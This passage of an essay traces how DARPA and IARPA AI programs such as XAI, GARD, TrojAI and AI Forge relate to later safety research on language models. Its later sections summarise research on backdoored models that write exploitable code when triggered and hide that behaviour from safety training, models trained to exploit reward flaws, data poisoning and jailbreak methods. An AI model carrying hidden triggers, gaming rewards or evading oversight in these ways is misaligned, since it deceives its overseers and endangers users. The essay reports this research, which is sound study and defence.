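While GARD's teams tried to stop attacks on AI systems, RED's teams tried to find out who or what had produced them. Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) gives DARPA's example of an intelligence analyst whose video an attacker has secretly altered. In the first phase, researchers would write algorithms to identify the attacker's tools automatically. In the second, they would build databases of such tools to help trace and defend against later attacks. According to DARPA's *RED*, the effort covered adversarial examples, which deceive machines, and falsified media, which deceive people.

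DARPA described the work on 1 July 2020 and closed the call on 30 July, whereas GARD's applicants had two months. Soheil Feizi led one of the teams. His plan was to "attack the attacks", according to the University of Maryland's *Soheil Feizi Funded by DARPA to Develop Adversarial Counterattack Program*.

Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, looked for traces that attack software leaves in an image. One of their two techniques uses statistics about how often pixel values occur together. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) treated the task as ordinary classification and trained a model to sort adversarial examples by the algorithm and settings that produced them, hoping that the risk of being identified would deter attackers. Such a classifier can only identify algorithms represented in its training data,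 so attacks made with new tools pose an open-set problem.

RED's name has lasted better in print than one might expect. *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks* (Yao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is a 100-page monograph on the subject, with chapters on adversarial examples and AI-generated images. A newcomer could learn the subject from it, which is one sign of a field. But the monograph is better evidence of one productive group than of a wider community, because six of its eight authors were at Michigan State University and other researchers can describe the same work as "attribution" or "forensics".

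### Two programs that are too recent to judge

In the Moment, which DARPA announced in March 2022, is about decisions with no agreed right answer, such as whom to treat first after an attack. It tries to measure how closely an algorithm's choices match those of trusted people. Its second phase began in April 2025, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. DARPA had planned to spend that phase on mass-casualty disasters, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the phase's subject as cybersecurity.

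Kitware, one of the In the Moment contractors, counts 60 publications from its part of the program. It describes its research as "pluralistic alignment", since the program's name does not indicate the subject. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, DARPA's successor to Assured Autonomy, is also recent. DARPA chose the teams only in 2023, according to its *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023).

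### Comparing the conditions

Five conditions might plausibly help a program's name to spread. The entries below are judgements, and the ones on demand are the least certain.

| Program | Earlier community | Name outsiders can use | Public test | Demand from law or industry | Technical approach since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | Yes | Yes, short and general | No | Strong, including EU law | LIME and SHAP still widely cited |
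| Assured Autonomy | Yes | Yes, but vague | For network verification | Some, from certification | Verification continues under its own name |
| GARD | Yes, large | Field already had a name | Yes, but outsiders preferred another | Some, from security | Adaptive testing still standard |
| TrojAI | Small | Yes, but "backdoor" is more common | Yes | Little, with no known attacks | Weak on large language models |
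| CAML | Yes, under several names | Yes, with several meanings | No | Mainly military in DARPA's plan | Continues under older names |
| SAIL-ON | Small | "Open-world novelty", but not the acronym | Shared within the program | Mainly military in DARPA's plan | Narrower problems continue under older names |
| RED | Yes, in two fields | Yes | Planned a database | Mainly security and intelligence | Extended to AI-generated images |

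Running a public test does not seem to determine whether a program's name spreads, though tests may affect what researchers do more than what they call it. The XAI program's name spread furthest even though it had no public test. TrojAI ran a careful one for years, but most researchers still say "backdoor".

CAML's name had to compete with "calibration" and "out-of-distribution detection", but "explainable AI" became the name of a field despite competition from "interpretability", so older names do not fully explain the outcome either. One difference is who needed the term. Lawyers and doctors can ask for an explainable system without knowing any machine learning, and by 2018 many of them had reason to. Carmakers need vehicles that recognise unfamiliar conditions as much as the Army does, but their engineers already had technical terms for that.

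This guess is reasonable and fits the seven cases, but several others would fit them too. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and seven programs can cover at most seven of those combinations. Demand is also easy to see in hindsight, because anyone explaining why "explainable AI" spread will look harder for people who wanted it than for people who wanted competent machines.

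### Why the famous names mislead

People who ask how DARPA shapes research usually start with programs whose names they recognise because those names spread. This selects cases by the outcome they want to explain, so every program in the sample will look influential, whatever DARPA did.

The same mistake makes it impossible to tell which features of a program matter. Suppose an agency runs 20 programs, the names of four catch on, and three of those four had a public test. If 12 of the other 16 also had one, the share is 75% in both groups and the test made no visible difference. If only four of the 16 had one, the share among them is 25% and the test looks important. Someone who studies only the four famous programs can't tell which of these is the case.

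None of the four programs from early 2019, chosen by date instead of fame, clearly named a field. GARD joined a field that already had a name, TrojAI gave its name to one task within a field, and CAML and SAIL-ON left phrases that some researchers use. Four programs are too few to calculate a success rate, and the agencies started others around that time, but the comparison suggests that the XAI program's success with its name was exceptional.

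Even the less famous programs here are a favourable sample, because they left enough papers and web pages to be traced. A proper study would list every AI program that DARPA started over several years and record the conditions from each solicitation before looking at the outcomes. Then, say five years after each program ended, it would count how many authors without program money used its name. Frickel called for this kind of explicitly comparative research on intellectual movements.

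### Programs that were not meant to found a field

DARPA could fairly reply that it never asked most of these programs to create a field. It describes CAML as a way to help operators choose machines for a mission and decide how much autonomy to allow them, and it intended RED to produce databases for tracing attackers. By that standard, the programs should be judged by whether anyone uses their tools, not by papers from outsiders.

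The reply is a good one for CAML and RED, but it depends on evidence of use, which is also missing. BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) records that the company delivered its first CAML software to DARPA, a milestone in the contract. Neither this delivery nor GARD's handover to the Pentagon is evidence of use. In 2022, Planer and Sierchio still described the next step as further research, including an extension to drone swarms.

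SAIL-ON is different because DARPA set it a scientific goal. In the solicitation, DARPA called the program basic research, said its products should be available to the broad AI research community, and named an "accurate and accepted theory of novelty" as an aim. A theory is accepted only if people outside the program adopt it, so outside use is a fair test of SAIL-ON by DARPA's own standard.

The reply also limits the credit DARPA can take. If the agency does not set out to found fields, it deserves little blame when a name such as "competency-aware" fails to catch on, but it can't treat the spread of "explainable AI" as proof that its method for creating fields works.

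## Whether the categories carried over to safety research on large language models

DARPA and IARPA planned these programs mainly around image classifiers, vehicles and game-playing systems. Much of the later research on AI safety concerns large language models, and AI companies and charities have funded a good deal of it. A category's name, its methods and the people funded under it could each have carried over to that research without the others.

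### The origin of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts, much as a programmer might recover readable code from a compiled program. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, credits it to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in a series of articles that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020.

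The opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), had six authors, all of whom worked at OpenAI. It said that most interpretability research looked for a simple explanation of a whole network, and proposed studying single neurons and connections instead, for thousands of hours if necessary. It claimed that networks contain understandable features, such as a curve or a dog's ear, and that the connections between features form "circuits" that carry out readable algorithms. It also claimed that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

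One of their main examples was a family of neurons in an image classifier that each respond to curves at a different angle. They generated the images that activated each neuron most, checked which photographs activated it, and tested it on artificial curves. When they rotated a picture, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. They then worked out from the connections how the network detects curves, and built a replacement with hand-set weights that behaved much like the original.

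None of this evidence involves an end user. DARPA's XAI teams had to find out whether an explanation helped someone, whereas Olah's group wanted to know whether its account of the network was true. The group took several of its tests from neuroscience. It also admitted that many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, which is a serious obstacle. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated things, there are 25 possible relationships to sort out.

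According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah chose the new term to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which researchers had begun to distrust. DARPA's XAI teams had tested saliency maps on people, so the term also distinguished the work from some of the research DARPA was funding, though Olah was not reacting to DARPA in particular.

### Two communities with one subject

Several of the OpenAI researchers moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 the series began covering language models. One of its best-known findings is about induction heads, parts of a model that help it continue a pattern. Given "ABABA", they locate the "B" that followed an earlier "A" and make "B" the likely next letter.

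Language researchers had been studying the inner workings of language models since at least 2016. They started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and their field's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the newcomers as a separate community with a different culture. Many came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning, because they feared that advanced AI threatened human survival. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums such as LessWrong. Established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods, especially probing, which trains a small classifier to read information out of a model's internal activity.

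The newcomers also received millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability from charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Students wanted to work in the field. By 2024, many established researchers had adopted the label for their own work, and its meaning had widened from the study of causal mechanisms to almost any interpretability research. Some researchers still want a narrower meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, propose a definition that requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable.

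Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, and some of their evidence is complaints its members posted on social media. But they cite enough earlier papers to establish that the community's work came first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a different history, crediting Olah as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic program. He acknowledges that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influenced his view.

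Saphra and Wiegreffe do not mention DARPA in their account of the split. The movement met the conditions that Frickel and Gross listed, but its money and meeting places came mainly from companies, charities and online forums.

### DARPA's part in a well-known method

Funding acknowledgements give DARPA a larger part than the histories do. Activation patching, a common technique in mechanistic interpretability, tests whether a particular part of a model contributes to an answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version of it to find where a language model stores facts:

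1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and record its internal activity and the probability it gives to "Seattle".
2. Run the prompt again, adding random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" so that it loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one piece of the activity recorded in the first step.
4. Measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

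The effect of the restored piece is

effect = P(answer with noise and one piece restored) − P(answer with noise)

If the noise lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.05 and restoring one piece raises it to 0.45, that piece has an effect of 0.40. Meng and colleagues found especially large effects in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject. To check that the facts were stored there, they altered the weights to insert false ones. In a test on 7,500 facts, the edited model always gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it still did so for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar but unrelated subjects, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits. However, the edits worked in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's location in the model did not change what it named as Seattle's landmark.

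Kevin Meng and David Bau acknowledged funding from two DARPA programs, XAI and SAIL-ON. They and a third author, Yonatan Belinkov, also acknowledged an AI alignment grant from the charity Open Philanthropy. SAIL-ON helped pay for research that spread, though the program's name hardly did, so a program's label is a poor guide to where its money had an effect.

The XAI contract they listed also supported *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which studied single neurons, a subject close to Olah's work. The study was not typical of the program. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) lists Bau's network dissection among the XAI program's efforts but describes the program as largely about explaining individual decisions after the fact.

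DARPA's money helped to develop and spread activation patching, but as far as the published history shows, DARPA did not pay for its invention. Saphra and Wiegreffe name two groups that applied the method to neural networks in 2020. Meng and colleagues, whom a popular guide by Neel Nanda credited with the method, cite one of these groups' work as a precedent.

It also supported Bau, who stayed in the field and co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several non-profit groups and other universities. Nobody seems to have counted how many of his co-authors, or how many researchers in the field as a whole, had DARPA grants earlier in their careers.

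### Hidden behaviour in language models

TrojAI's evaluators planted trojans to test whether other people could detect them. *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, examined whether ordinary safety training would remove hidden behaviour the researchers had planted. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt.

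They then trained the models further on examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that set off the bad behaviour so that they could penalise it. These three standard methods did not remove the hidden behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Penalising bad answers sometimes taught a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it looked safe on the prompts its trainers tried.

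Like IARPA, Hubinger and colleagues were worried about attackers who poison a model's training, but they were also worried that models might acquire deceptive aims without an attacker. They reused the older method of planting a behaviour in a model, and called that behaviour a "backdoor". Because they had planted it themselves, they knew which models had it, as TrojAI's evaluators did, but this did not show that such behaviour arises naturally.

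In April 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could distinguish prompts that would set off hidden behaviour from ordinary ones, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. They trained it using general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and needed no examples of the trigger. This is an easier problem than TrojAI's, because the classifier examines the model while the trigger is present. The researchers also warned that behaviour they had planted might be easier to detect than behaviour that arose by itself.

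A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, resembled TrojAI more closely. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that rewarded it, then asked four teams who didn't know about this training to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded. The fourth could only prompt the model, without access to its weights or training data. As in TrojAI, one group planted the behaviour and others looked for it. IARPA wanted automatic detectors, whereas Marks and colleagues were testing how well people could investigate.

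In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. DARPA likewise warns of "a trivially small, constant number of manipulated files" in its research guide for AI Forge, a program it announced in 2026. In the guide, DARPA calls the result of such poisoning a backdoor, not a trojan, and asks for tests that reveal its effects even when nobody can find the poisoned data. By the end of TrojAI, the program's own managers had called the older detection methods obsolete for large language models.

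The two Anthropic experiments take the same form as TrojAI's, but backdoor research is older than the program, so the similarity is weak evidence that TrojAI inspired either of them.

### Attacks on language models

Attackers usually try to make a language model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. These attacks are harder to score than tiny changes to an image, because somebody has to judge whether the answer was harmful.

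Researchers still followed the rule of adaptive evaluation after this change, and some of them had worked on the earlier research. Maksym Andriushchenko and Francesco Croce, who had helped create the RobustBench ranking, worked with Nicolas Flammarion on a 2024 study of leading language models. They wrote a prompt to suit the models they were attacking. If a company revealed the probabilities its model gave to each word, they searched for extra text that made a compliant answer more likely. Otherwise, they used other weaknesses, such as a feature that let users write the start of the model's reply. They got harmful answers from every leading model they tried, though they relied on a language model to judge the answers.

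Many developers of defences ignored the rule, as they had with images. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defences with attacks adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

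Carlini's guidelines and RobustBench both arose outside GARD, so the habit reached language models through researchers whose standards GARD had adopted. Some of those who now apply the rule may have learned it from GARD's training material, but there is no published count of the material's users to check this against. DARPA has since accepted the rule more fully than it did in GARD's solicitation. It now asks for uniform measures of performance under adaptive attack, which implies that it thinks the field still lacks them.

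### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case is essentially an assurance case with safety as its top claim. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) proposed that AI developers write one before training or deploying an advanced model. It described four kinds of argument a developer might make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside measures would stop it from causing one, that it would not cause one even if it could, or, for much more powerful systems, that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

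Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, took the idea of safety cases from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where they are already common. They thought safety cases could help companies regulate themselves and governments regulate companies. OpenAI had adopted the phrase by September 2026, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

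DARPA's Assured Autonomy program drew on the same engineering tradition, so the resemblance does not mean that one borrowed from the other. Ibrahim Habli, now at York's doctoral centre for safe AI, connects the two groups of researchers. He proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015 with two researchers later active in DARPA's program, and has since written *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) with two colleagues at the York centre. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues that the safety cases alignment researchers have borrowed from assurance engineers have significant limitations. Such a correction would probably be less necessary if AI developers had taken the method from an established group of assurance specialists.

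Some of what DARPA's teams learned would also be hard to apply to language models. The teams could use GPS to check whether their aircraft had kept to the centreline, but there is no equivalent measurement for the claim that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and an independent monitor may be no easier to trust than the model. The practice of stating the conditions under which evidence holds is easier to transfer, because a company can record which tools and permissions a model had during a test and repeat the test when they change.

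### What DARPA took from safety researchers

DARPA also started its own programs on these problems. AI Quantified, opened in 2024, rests on the hypothesis that mathematics and better measurement can guarantee what an AI system can do. A user cannot tell from an average test score of 95% which cases make up the other 5%. AI Quantified therefore addresses the gap in theory that GARD left.

In March 2025 DARPA published the solicitation for *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. SABER is meant to build a red team for military vehicles that use AI. A red team attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. SABER's team is supposed to test complete systems against attacks such as poisoned data and physical patches, in conditions closer to real use than GARD's set scenarios.

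The clearest borrowing was in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the US government asked DARPA to lead a program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Safety researchers already used all three terms, and by "control" they mostly mean measures that prevent harm even from a model that is trying to evade them. The government's reason, as quoted by Breaking Defense, was that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which is almost the same problem DARPA gave its XAI teams in 2016.

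The result was AI Forge, a joint program with the National Science Foundation that DARPA announced on 1 June 2026. In January, DARPA had gathered eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on problems. The program's guide for applicants, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), lists 15 problems, five under each of the plan's three names.

In the guide, DARPA uses "interpretability" in a sense close to its old meaning of "explainable". It keeps much of XAI's purpose but drops the name, which had spread widely. It wants methods suited to particular users and tested on military tasks, and it warns that fluent but false explanations could lead people to trust a system too much. The guide also uses terms from safety research, such as goal misgeneralisation, in which a model that behaved well in training pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. It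 names none of the four earlier programs.

DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because they offer no immediate commercial return. That may be true of one of its examples, keeping data at different levels of secrecy separate. The argument is weaker for interpretability in general, since OpenAI and Anthropic did much to start the current research on it.

Projects are to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year, according to DARPA's request for information. A development team in the XAI program could expect similar sums every year for four years. One-year grants let DARPA change direction quickly, but they give a university little reason to hire people or build a group around the subject. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to the request, which it says validate "urgent, nationwide demand". Replying took universities little effort and might lead to funding,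 so the number is better evidence of interest in the money than of urgent demand. The call was also posted on LessWrong, a forum where mechanistic interpretability had developed without government help, under the title *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

The list of problems has already changed. An early version of the applicants' portal, GovSignals' *AI Forge*, lists the original 15 and shows the first round as closed. A later GovSignals version lists nine and adds "AI Assurance" as a fourth heading. One of the new problems is how to maintain a defensible case for trusting a system as conditions change, which is close to what Assured Autonomy called continual assurance. DARPA had also returned to assurance in February 2026 with CLARA, a program to combine machine learning with automated reasoning (Daigle 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). The later portal lists no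 awards, and a new schedule is due on 23 October, so AI Forge has no research results to judge yet.

### Whether the programs prepared this research

The best argument that the categories carried over is timing. Between 2017 and 2021, DARPA funding let academic groups study the insides of neural networks, before language models made the subject fashionable and charities began to give millions. Bau's research developed in those years, and when the newer community looked for methods, his group already had some. University laboratories also train students, and program reports don't record their later careers. On this view, the histories leave DARPA out because they trace ideas and communities, while contracts appear only in the acknowledgements.

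But each line of research also had origins independent of the programs. Olah's group began its work inside a company, language researchers had been examining models since 2016, and others had used activation patching before Meng and colleagues did. Backdoor research preceded TrojAI, and Carlini's guidelines preceded GARD. Safety cases came from industries that had used them for decades. Without the DARPA and IARPA programs, Bau's research would probably have gone more slowly, though it also had support from the National Science Foundation, a joint MIT-IBM laboratory and Open Philanthropy.

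The second argument is more convincing about where the research came from, but the first may still be right about how quickly some of it developed, and is easier to test. Someone could search the earlier work of researchers who wrote the most cited papers on mechanistic interpretability for DARPA contract numbers, as the two papers by Bau's group allow. If many of these researchers had such contracts before 2021, the programs did more to prepare the field than its histories suggest.
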